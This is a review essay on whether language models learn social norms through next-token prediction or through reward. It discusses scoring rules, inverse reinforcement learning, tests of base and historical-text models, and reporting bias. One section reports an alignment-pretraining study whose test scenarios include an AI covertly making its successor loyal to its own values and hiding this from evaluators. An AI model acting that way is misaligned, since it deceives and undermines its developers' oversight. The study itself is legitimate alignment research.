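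When a quarter of the examples contained the steps, next-token training produced a model that wrote out the steps in about a quarter of its sampled answers, because it had learned the proportions of its data. Its short answers were guesses, so overall it was right about 62.5% of the time. The researchers then switched to rewarding correct answers. Answers with steps were right far more often than short ones, so they made up a growing share of what the algorithm reinforced, until the model was right every time and its answers had grown from one token to fifty. Preference training would similarly favour whichever answers raters like, though developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model.

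### Rewards for honest probabilities

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probabilities she stated and what then happened. It is strictly proper if she maximises her expected payment only by stating the probabilities she believes. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and it pays log q(y), which is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. Another strictly proper rule charges a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 70/25/5 expects to lose 0.445 on average by stating those probabilities and 0.60 by declaring the handshake certain.

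A reinforcement learner whose action is to state probabilities, and whose reward is a strictly proper score, would therefore also learn how often people shake hands, nod and hug. The important distinction is between scoring a whole set of probabilities and scoring a single choice. Calling an algorithm supervised or reinforcement learning doesn't determine which of these it does.

Two recent methods illustrate this by applying reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. In *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a short chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the token that actually follows, compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that does no reasoning. *RLP* proves that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy. If the copy gave each greeting a probability of one third,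 reasoning that led the model to 70/25/5 would earn about 0.35 on average, and reasoning that led it to 98% for the handshake would lose about 0.30.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, also have the model reason before it predicts, but they prompt it for "the most probable next token" and give a reward of 1 if the predicted token matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. On the hardest tokens in their test set, this training raised accuracy to 23.75%, from 20.43% for the original model's ordinary predictions. Accuracy measures only how often the top choice is right, not whether the model kept sensible probabilities for the alternatives, which the reward gave it no incentive to do. They also started with a model already trained in reasoning and used mathematical text, so their results provide little evidence about learning social conventions from scratch.

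The form of the score can also vary by degrees. Wu, Wang and colleagues altered the implicit reward in pretraining to concentrate more probability on the observed token, and trained models of 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The models' predictions became more peaked, but a standard measure of fit to the text settled at similarly low values. Developers can evidently depart somewhat from the ordinary loss without visibly worsening overall fit, though such a change might affect rare continuations that have little effect on the average.

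A reinforcement learner may not pursue reward any more than a predictor does. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should not expect policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world to produce reward optimizers by default. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses, for instance, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. On his account, reward is something that changes the network. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An algorithm that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward would be a clear example.

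If Turner is right about policy gradients, even a model trained extensively on ratings may silence the phone without seeking approval. Training on ratings and training on prediction both change the model's weights. To compare the two stages, we then have to ask which behaviours those changes favour and in which situations, and we can leave out the model's supposed motives.

### Recovering a reward from a predictor

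Another argument starts from the finished model and uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make someone's recorded behaviour optimal. For example, a researcher who watches a driver brake before every bend might infer a reward for staying on the road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains how text generation provides every part of this framework except the reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added.

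Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that ordinary next-token training has already supplied it. Their argument uses an agent that values both reward and variety. Such an agent does not always take the best action, but chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s and α sets how much the agent values variety. A language model has the same form, since it turns a raw score for each token, called a logit, into a probability by the same exponential formula. Finding the Q that best explains the writers' choices is then the same optimisation problem as next-token prediction, and the logits solve it. Subtracting the value of the next state from Q leaves the reward for a single token:

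r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here V is the value of a state and s′ is the text after the new token. If we add up the rewards over a complete answer, the V terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt. The total is α times the log-probability of the answer, plus a constant for that prompt. With α = 1, the handshake's total reward is about 1.03 higher than the nod's and 2.64 higher than the hug's. An agent that values variety as the formula assumes would choose the greetings 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, the same probabilities we started with. An agent that cared only about the reward would always shake hands.

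*Beyond Imitation* (2025) reaches a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning and uses the recovered reward in a further round of reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues report that their version can outperform reward models trained on human ratings. The construction therefore has practical uses and is more than a change of notation.

The predictor is still not a reward learner, because the reward is derived from the trained probabilities and played no part in producing them. A reward can be derived from a weather forecast in the same way. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, we can set the reward for rain at log 0.7 and the reward for a dry day at log 0.3. The 70/30 split then maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of variety. Such a reward exists for any set of positive probabilities, so its existence is no evidence about how the probabilities arose.

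The recovered reward isn't unique either. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards explain the same behaviour, so even someone who knew exactly what the writers do could not recover their true reward. For example, adding a bonus for entering a polite passage and an equal penalty for leaving it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims a unique solution, but only by adding a maximum-entropy assumption and selecting the smallest reward that fits.

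The interpretation of the reward also depends on who wrote the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the result of Li, Xu and colleagues assumes the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by experts. That is plausible for carefully chosen answers, but less so for web text, which contains spam, quarrels and bad advice, and whose many authors were not pursuing one goal. The formula still gives a reward for such text, but that reward may describe preferences nobody ever held.

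### Frequency and approval

Li, Xu and colleagues note that an answer that occurs often in the training data will receive a higher reward, because the model will give it a higher probability. Frequency may be a good guide to quality for a mathematics problem with many correct solutions online, but it may not be a good guide to how people should behave in a library. If stories mention phones ringing in reading rooms more often than phones staying silent, the recovered reward could be higher for a ringing phone, even if all those stories treat the ringing as rude.

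The theorem about cross-entropy has the same limitation. It concerns the distribution of text, which differs from the distribution of behaviour because writers leave out what they take for granted. A novelist may skip twenty handshakes and describe the one hug. Even accurate frequencies of behaviour would not reveal a norm. In two offices, people might shake hands 70% of the time, nod 25% and hug 5%, but a hug from a colleague could be a breach of manners in one office, while people in the other rarely think of hugging. A model that predicted only the greeting would assign the same three probabilities and have the same loss in both.

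The offices differ in what happens after the hug. In the first, someone stiffens or apologises, or complains about it to a friend that evening. If writers record these reactions, the loss trains the model to predict them too. A developer can also ask the model for a judgement. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that their formula covers an existing grading method, in which the model reads an answer and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the grade is the probability of "Yes". A developer could ask in the same way whether the hug was acceptable. The probability of "Yes" to that question is different from the probability of a hug, and the same model can supply both. The mathematics does not guarantee that the text contains enough of these reactions and judgements, or that a model of limited size learns them.

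## Tests of base models and of models trained on altered text

Researchers can test base models for knowledge of norms, because nobody has yet scored anything these models wrote. They can also change a model's training text and see whether its behaviour changes. Changing the text gives stronger evidence about causes, but it usually requires training a new model for each version.

### Testing a model that does not answer questions

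A base model may not answer a question, so researchers measure the probabilities it assigns to text they supply. They give it the start of a scene, such as "Her phone rang in the reading room and she", and compute the probability of each of two endings, "switched it off" and "answered it". The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

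The raw numbers can mislead, because a long ending or a rare word has a low probability whatever the norm is. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on text written up to that year and corrected for length when they measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised it:

bits per byte = −ln q(description | prompt) / (ln 2 × length of the description in bytes)

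A low value means that the model found the description predictable. This formula doesn't correct for word choice, but a researcher can do that by keeping the two endings and changing the place. Let s be the ending in which the woman switches the phone off and t the ending in which she takes the call. The effect of the place is

ln [q(s | library) / q(t | library)] − ln [q(s | station) / q(t | station)]

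Suppose a model gives s a probability of 2% and t a probability of 1% in the library, but gives s 1% and t 5% in a railway station. The ratios of s to t are 2 and 0.2, and the difference between their logarithms is ln 10, or about 2.3. If "switched it off" is a more common phrase, that raises both ratios, and the effect largely cancels out in the difference. A model that had learned the phrase but nothing about libraries would therefore score close to zero.

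The other method is to put a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one. The base model continues the pattern, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the possible answers. However, the examples can teach content as well as format. *Introducing talkie* describes an extreme case, in which a model trained only on text from before 1931 could write some correct Python programs after a few demonstrations in the prompt, although Python did not exist until decades later. A careful tester therefore takes the examples from different settings than the test items.

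Small changes in wording also affect the results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked each question in eight formats, covering both orders of the answers. They also added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to the last part of pretraining so that their base models could handle the format.

An older benchmark, *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024), shows what can happen without such precautions. It has 12,383 multiple-choice questions from an American school curriculum, and guessing would score 38.4%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 89.4% and LLaMA2-70B-Chat 84.2%, both after preference training. The researchers report that the chat model did 38.6% better than its base version, LLaMA2-70B, and attribute the difference to human feedback. If they mean percentage points, the base model scored about 46%, not much better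 than guessing.

But they asked the questions without worked examples, so the base model may not have treated them as questions to answer. Their results also include UnifiedQA, an earlier model that learned to answer questions by imitation, without human ratings. Its largest version scored 67.5%, so much of what the benchmark measures doesn't require ratings. Much of the benchmark also isn't about norms in Bicchieri's sense. It has 10,068 language arts questions, including one that asks which of four sentences states a fact.

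### One act, three labels

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms in a form that suits these methods better. Earlier collections usually recorded judgements about whether someone in a short story had behaved properly. Ziems and colleagues instead gave crowd workers in the United States a behaviour and a place, and asked them to describe situations in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected there. A situation can specify a person's role, age, nationality or current activity, and details such as the time of day. GPT-3 suggested the roles and behaviours, but people decided when each behaviour would be acceptable.

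Their example of dancing covers all three labels. People expect a professional dancer to dance. It is okay for a young child to dance in a hospital waiting room, but unexpected for an adult there to visit a dying relative. The norms for drinking coffee also depend on the person and the setting. A café encourages its customers to drink coffee, but a barista who drinks it while working breaks a norm, as does a child who drinks it in a classroom.

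To test a base model on the coffee example, a researcher could write a prompt with the three dancing cases, each with its place, person, act and label, and then a fourth case with a café, a working barista, a cup of coffee and a blank label. The model should give "unexpected" a higher probability in this prompt than in one where a customer replaces the barista. Only the person differs between the two prompts, so a model that had merely learned that coffee goes with cafés would give "unexpected" nearly the same probability in both.

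Some combinations are harder because you can't tell whether they are acceptable from whether their parts are. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is typically okay to drink soda while working and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A learner with one fixed response to soda and another to waiters would get this wrong. Delphi, a system trained on earlier collections of norms, made errors of this sort. It judged it inappropriate to yell or to ask someone personal questions about their sex life, although people yell on roller coasters and doctors ask such questions at routine check-ups.

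A model that answers correctly may still score poorly on NormBank, because outside evaluators judged only about half of its entries fully correct. Some disagreements arose from differences in what evaluators knew. For example, one person marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at their New Year, while another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The label "expected" also covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, which a test of norms should separate.

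### Why a chat model's score can't settle the matter

The most impressive results on everyday norms come from chat models. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average American rating, and compared each model's average error with each person's distance from the group average.

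| Model | Average error, rounded to whole ratings | Share of people it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The models estimated the average rating, while each person gave their own. Someone who knows that most Americans disapprove of cursing on a bus, but doesn't mind it, therefore counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting the shared standard. That is partly true, but the comparison would be fairer if people had also estimated the average. Even without the comparison to people, the models' estimates tracked the differences between scenarios impressively well. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings, and those of Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest of the four, for 82%.

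Strimling and colleagues conclude that such knowledge can come from "statistical learning over linguistic data alone". The result supports their case against theories that understanding norms requires a body and a social life, since preference training gives a model neither. But it doesn't show that predicting text was enough, because the researchers tested no base model. All four models they tested were released chat models whose training had included human or machine ratings.

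The models' errors give a little evidence about where their knowledge came from. All four models overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the movies, estimating between 6.1 and 7.5 when the average rating was 4.6. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films show more romance in cinemas than other cinema-goers would welcome. If so, the models learned this error from text, because raters who go to the cinema would have no reason to teach it. The models also rated mumbling at the movies below 2, whereas people gave it an average of 4, perhaps because mumbling disturbs an audience less than talking. The word "mumbling" has bad associations in most contexts, and the models may have applied them here too.

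The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. We would expect this if they had learned from similar text, but developers who collect similar ratings could produce the same pattern.

### Base models that refuse, and text that contains chatbots

Tests of base models provide evidence about one norm, that an assistant should refuse harmful requests. In 2024, *Base LLMs refuse too* reported results for three base models: Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. The researchers presented 100 harmful instructions in a format that led each model to continue as an assistant, had it choose the most probable token at every step, and counted replies that began with phrases like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat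 versions. Both base and chat models refused 3% of harmless requests.

A reader of the report suggested that this happens because a refusal is a reasonable guess about what comes next when a text shows an assistant receiving a harmful instruction. Another reader added that a base model would probably predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman". If that is right, the model has learned how particular characters behave, and the prompt determines which character it continues as.

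Other readers doubted that these were base models in the traditional sense. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many chatbot answers, including refusals, have since been posted on the web. Developers also add such material deliberately. For Qwen2, the next generation, they used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and included instructions with answers, according to its technical report. One reader suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered its pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", so a preference about the model's output had already affected its training data.

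A model trained on such text may have absorbed the products of preference training without ever receiving a reward. Raters scored an earlier chatbot's answers, those answers got into the corpus, and the new model learned to predict them. This undermines any claim that the new model got its norms from ordinary human writing. It weakens the claim that prediction can teach norms less, since the new model learned by prediction regardless of who wrote the text. If the corpus was contaminated, the considerate ending in the library story could reflect the preferences of some company's raters, but the base model would still have learned it without being rewarded.

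LLaMA 1 is a cleaner case because its developers trained it on data from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while those of the chat model built on it included long moral explanations. Many were also what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", claims not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. One of the researchers' guesses is that these occur because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online. A model could repeat such a sentence without having learned anything about harm.

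If the 3% refusal rate on harmless requests is an average over the same three base models, LLaMA 1 refused at most about a tenth of those requests, even if it accounted for all the refusals. A stock apology with no connection to harm should have turned up about as often for harmless requests as for harmful ones. So older human text does seem to have taught LLaMA 1 to treat harmful requests differently, though not to explain itself the way a chat assistant does. The researchers also tested Pythia, an openly documented model with 12 billion parameters. It refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt, and often just wrote nonsense.

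All of these rates depend on matching opening phrases, which misses refusals that are worded differently and counts confused replies that happen to start with "I'm sorry". They also concern how an assistant should behave, and provide little evidence about what a base model knows about cafés and churches.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can keep chatbots out of the training text by using only writing from long before they existed. They can also use models trained on such writing to test the prediction by Leibo and colleagues that models trained on text from different periods would absorb different norms.

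Talkie has 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. For comparison, they also released a model with the same architecture, trained on web text with the same amount of computation. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reproduces talkie's answer to a question about visiting cards. According to the answer, a gentleman leaves one of his own cards, takes none of the lady's, and calls no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer.

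The answer about visiting cards appears in an exchange, so it probably came from the version of talkie that its developers tuned for conversation, and it may not show what pretraining on old text taught. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they fine-tuned that version on questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, then gave it preference training with another language model as the judge. The model could have learned the rules about visiting cards from the manuals during fine-tuning. Testing what pretraining taught would require comparing the probabilities that the base version gives to text in which a gentleman leaves a card and to text in which he doesn't.

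Luo and colleagues took more care to keep modern habits out of their conversational model, TypewriterLM. They built its sample answers from documents written before 1914, and a program rejected any answer with a word that wasn't in the source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "thou". Modern models did help to write and select the matching questions. The researchers also tested the base version by measuring how improbable it rated descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained on historical text rated events after their cut-off dates as less probable than earlier ones, while the ratings from Llama 3.1, a modern model, varied little with the date of the event.

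Predicting manners is different from predicting wars and inventions, and the closest test that Luo and colleagues report is HellaSwag, a benchmark on which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to an everyday scene. The base version of TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, talkie's base version 49.8%, and the modern base model Qwen3-4B 65.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models trained on old books evidently learned some everyday common sense from them, though the gap to the modern model may partly reflect the benchmark's modern scenes and wording. Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. A researcher could give each model the same scene, perhaps a married woman applying for a job, and see how the probable endings change with the cut-off date.

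Some historical models clearly reproduce the attitudes in their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained from scratch on text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of the models continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one, with 107 million parameters, produced a stock antisemitic character of the period, and the larger, with 349 million, invented population statistics. The larger one continued the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that" with a birth notice. Reward had no part in producing the hostile column, so the model must have learned it from the text. But this is one sample from each model, and as the researchers note, their phrase named the topic. We can learn from it what such columns said, but much less about what the period's readers would have approved of. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly warns that a classical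 Chinese model with a cut-off in 1840 reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

Collections of old text can still contain newer material. The talkie report calls models trained on old text "contamination-free by construction", but Luo and colleagues found that talkie could name the American president of 1936. Scanned books pick up library stamps, catalogue entries and later editors' notes. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model can predict events, since a single note can reveal the answer. It matters less for tests of norms, because a library stamp can reveal a date but teaches a model little about a later generation's manners.

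It is harder to tell what the norms in such a model represent. Books make up more than 97% of the text behind TypewriterLM, so it learned mainly from what people who wrote books chose to put in them. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. Its benchmark requires models to answer as specific kinds of people, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. This specificity is sensible because a model that has learned the average of a century may not know what any particular group expected.

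Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own use of talkie in *Time Machine Experiments*. They had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then guess whether the model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. This finding is about the participants rather than the models. Both models had been through post-training, and the researchers warn that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off date. The web-trained version of talkie comes closest, but web pages differ from books and patents in much more than age.

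### Adding and removing writing about AI

Researchers can identify a cause more easily when they change one subject in a corpus and leave the rest alone. An early experiment by Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) changed much more. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, they continued training a small version of GPT-2 separately on three collections of stories, and human judges labelled the sentences each model generated. After training on science-fiction plots, 27% of the sentences violated social norms, compared with 58% after short everyday stories and 73% after a catalogue of plots for writers. The text made a large difference, but each model also started from sentences in its own collection, and two of the three tests used only 50 starting sentences.

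The same researchers then penalised the models for sentences that a classifier labelled as violations. For the science-fiction plots and the writers' catalogue, they adapted a classifier originally trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic about one boy who always misbehaves and another who never does. That classifier did not work well on the everyday stories, so they trained a separate one for those, using labels they collected themselves. The shares fell to 18%, 23% and 53%, so the choice of text and the choice of reward both substantially affected the same measure.

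Developers can also bring people's preferences into pretraining, and Tice and colleagues credit Korbak and colleagues (2023) with an early attempt. If raters scored every passage in a corpus and a model learned to predict each passage with its score at the top, asking for a high score would get the model to write text like the highly rated passages. The ratings would shape what the model can do, but nobody would have rewarded anything it wrote. Human ratings can therefore be part of what a model learns to predict, and their use in training doesn't by itself make the model's behaviour a reinforced response.

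Tice and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion of higher quality, and varied only what the text included about AI. For one model, they removed documents that mentioned AI, along with hostile descriptions of other intelligent machines and creatures. The filter flagged about 9% of the main corpus. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and plot summaries.

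The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, although its own preferences may then disappear, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues call actions like the second misaligned. They had written the invented documents around scenarios drawn from articles, podcasts and similar sources, so they held back a separate set based on textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

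| Text about AI in pretraining | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Nobody had rewarded any of these models, so the differences come from what they learned to predict. The drop from 40% to 6% is especially informative because none of the invented documents were about the textbook scenarios. Without any raters, the model had learned something general from the documents about how AI systems behave, and it applied this to new cases.

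The ordinary model picked the misaligned action close to half the time, about what random choice would produce. The model trained with most of the writing about AI removed picked it 31% of the time. That model may have relied on what it had learned about people, since text about people mostly presents deceiving one's employer as wrong. Tice and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the wording of the options could also explain the result.

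The effect of the documents about AI behaving badly is harder to explain. They added 6 percentage points on the article scenarios and nothing on the textbook ones, less than expected if a base model simply copied the conduct its text described most often. Perhaps the ordinary text already contained so many stories of treacherous machines that adding more made little difference. The model trained on these documents also seemed to become better behaved during the last part of pretraining, while the researchers were still training it on them, and they have no clear explanation for this.

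The invented documents came from other language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. As with the contaminated web text, those models' preference training may have shaped much of the content, even though the new model only predicted it. Each document also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing good behaviour from the effect of reading reasons for it, and only the reasons state what an AI system ought to do. Because of the cost of training, the researchers trained each version only once, so their error bars cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

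All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of imitation on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the model trained with documents about good behaviour 9%, so a gap of 25 percentage points remained. The effect of the documents about bad behaviour did not last, and the model trained with them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, possibly because examples of bad conduct had made it easier to identify and discourage in later training.

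The timing of the documents about good behaviour mattered less than one might expect. When Tice and colleagues added them only in an extra stage at the end, about 1% of pretraining, the model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time after post-training. A model trained on such documents throughout pretraining made that choice 13.2% of the time, although it had read about ten times as many.

However, the post-training was a fairly weak test of whether the effects of pretraining last. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power. The model trained on documents about good behaviour even got slightly worse during post-training. If raters had scored the kind of behaviour that the scenarios tested, post-training might have narrowed the gap much further.

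## Tests that separate what is common from what is approved

Ordinary text mixes examples of behaviour with reasons for it, as do the invented documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. To find out whether a model has learned what people usually do or what they approve of, researchers need cases where the two differ.

### What writers leave out

If writers describe one hug but leave out twenty handshakes, their text misrepresents how often each happens. Researchers call this distortion reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) credits Gordon and Van Durme (2013) with pointing out that it can affect language models.

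Selective reporting can greatly distort how common an event appears. Suppose people make 50,000 visits to a library, and a phone rings during 1,000 of them. If writers describe one in ten of the visits with a ringing phone and one in a thousand of the others, the written record will contain 100 visits with a ringing phone and 49 without. A model that matched these proportions would assign a probability of about two-thirds to a phone ringing during a visit, although it happens on only one visit in fifty.

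Colours are a convenient test because researchers can compare a model's answers with what people see. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the colours models gave to objects matched the text more closely than they matched people's perception. On average, the models amplified the bias, by 5.23% for objects with one typical colour and 6.26% for objects with several. Liu and colleagues then tested much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3. Their results suggest that very large models can overcome the kinds of reporting bias that come from which words occur close together.

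Reporting bias may be harder to overcome for events than for colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites Shwartz and Choi (2020) among the evidence that models can partly overcome the bias by generalising, but argues that it still makes it harder for them to tell likely events from unlikely ones. People who depend on what others say can have the same problem. The paper mentions research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours reflected the poor information about colour in sighted people's language.

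A defender of the expectation account can reply that writers also record blame, praise and rules, from which a model can learn what people approve of, however often phones ring in its training text. A description of the other readers looking startled is also evidence that ringing is rare. So a model could badly overestimate how often people break a norm and still learn that it is a norm.

However, reporting bias also affects which reactions writers describe. A reader who complains about a ringing phone makes a better story than one who sighs and turns the page. If writers describe complaints much more often than sighs, a model could correctly learn that people disapprove of ringing phones but greatly overestimate how often they complain.

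### What people do about a breach

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, found errors of this sort. The team, which includes Bicchieri, studied what they call second-order social reasoning, which means anticipating who will respond to a breach and how, as well as recognising the breach. They took 450 descriptions of everyday breaches, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear, from an existing collection and had 871 people judge three each. The raters said how strangers, acquaintances, and close friends and family would respond, and how they should. Responses included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting or praising the person, and informing an authority. Six language models answered the same questions.

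Raters expected inaction in 22% of their responses for close friends and family, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same groups. All six models tended to predict sanctions where the raters expected inaction. The three models with public weights overestimated gossip most, by up to 66% among acquaintances. The three commercial models and one of the public ones did predict more inaction from strangers, so they had evidently learned something about who is entitled to intervene. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

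Rai and colleagues describe doing nothing as the usual response in most social contexts. Their figures support this for strangers, but raters expected close friends and family to confront someone more often than to do nothing. The study recorded only what raters expected and did not observe what people did. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. If these raters did, the models are even further from real behaviour than from the raters' answers.

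The models were better at predicting what raters said observers *would* do than what they said observers *should* do, at least for close friends and acquaintances. Rai and colleagues think this suggests models are better at picking up regularities in behaviour than at representing the normative expectations behind them. But raters may agree less about what an observer should do, which would make those answers harder for anyone to predict. Also, a rater who says an observer should speak up is giving her own opinion, whereas a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense is a belief about what other people think.

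Rai and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the models' harshness. Training text may contain too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint, a reporting bias that would affect a model in pretraining. The other causes involve post-training, which may reward decisive answers or, through safety policies, push models to condemn bad behaviour openly. The researchers tested only instruction-tuned models, which have been through post-training, and say the origin of the bias remains open. If base models given the same scenarios also assigned too much probability to a stranger's rebuke, that would suggest the bias comes from the training text.

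One of their findings looks more like the effect of reinforcement. In the human answers, a sanction became gradually more likely as the observer's emotion grew stronger, but several models gave a sanction a probability close to 1 even when the emotion was moderate. A model that had learned in detail how people behave should have given more intermediate probabilities.

However, post-training can make a model's answers too uniform even if its knowledge is more detailed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that such models can describe how answers should be distributed but fail to reproduce that distribution when they answer one question at a time. In three model families, the instruction-tuned versions reproduced it less accurately than the base versions, which weren't reliable either. The steep rise in predicted sanctions could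 therefore reflect how the models produce answers rather than a lack of knowledge about milder reactions.

### Samples that shift towards an ideal

When people name the first number that comes to mind, it tends to be a compromise between what they think is normal and what they think is good. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested whether GPT-4 does the same. They asked it for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, then for the ideal number, and then for the first number that came to mind. Each question was in a separate conversation. If A is the average, I the ideal and S the spontaneous answer, or sample, their measure of the shift is

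(A − S) / (A − I)

The shift is 0 if the sample equals the average and 1 if it equals the ideal. In earlier research on people, participants put the average at 3.38 hours and the ideal at 1.63, and their samples averaged 2.87, a shift of 0.29. GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, a shift of only 0.07.

Across 36 such concepts, GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its average for 24, which Sivaprasad and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.033). This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 answered almost every question with a similar small number. Its samples averaged between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 concepts, including 3.7 for the number of calories a person consumes in a day. For most concepts, the average was above 3 and the ideal was below the average. A program that answered "3" to every question would have been on the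 ideal side for 26 concepts, two more than GPT-4.

Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids this problem. The prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours and grades of 100 people, with the hours drawn from a bell-shaped distribution (mean 45, standard deviation 10). In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and longer hours earned better grades. In the other, doctors warned against long hours and shorter ones earned better grades. The researchers then asked GPT-4 either for the average or for the first number that came to mind.

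GPT-4's estimates of the average stayed close to the true value whether glubbing was healthy or harmful, but its samples averaged 46.7 hours in the healthy version and 36.5 in the harmful one. When the prompt gave the hours without grades, the samples did not differ significantly from the estimated averages, and random grades produced no significant shift. A default number can't explain this pattern. GPT-4 could report what was common when asked, but information about what was good also affected the number it picked.

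The size of the effect depended on the wording. Across the ten versions of the question that Sivaprasad and colleagues tried, the samples were 1.5 to 2.8 hours above the estimated average when more was better, and 1.3 to 5.9 hours below it when less was better. The shift persisted even when they told the model to make its number follow the distribution. *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, an informal set of runs on GPT-4o mini from May 2026, found less of this effect. The model shifted towards its ideal on only 11 of 25 everyday concepts, and on invented ones it showed almost no shift when the prompt told it to ignore the grades. These runs were few and used different wording, so they don't refute the original experiment, but the effect may be less general than it first seemed.

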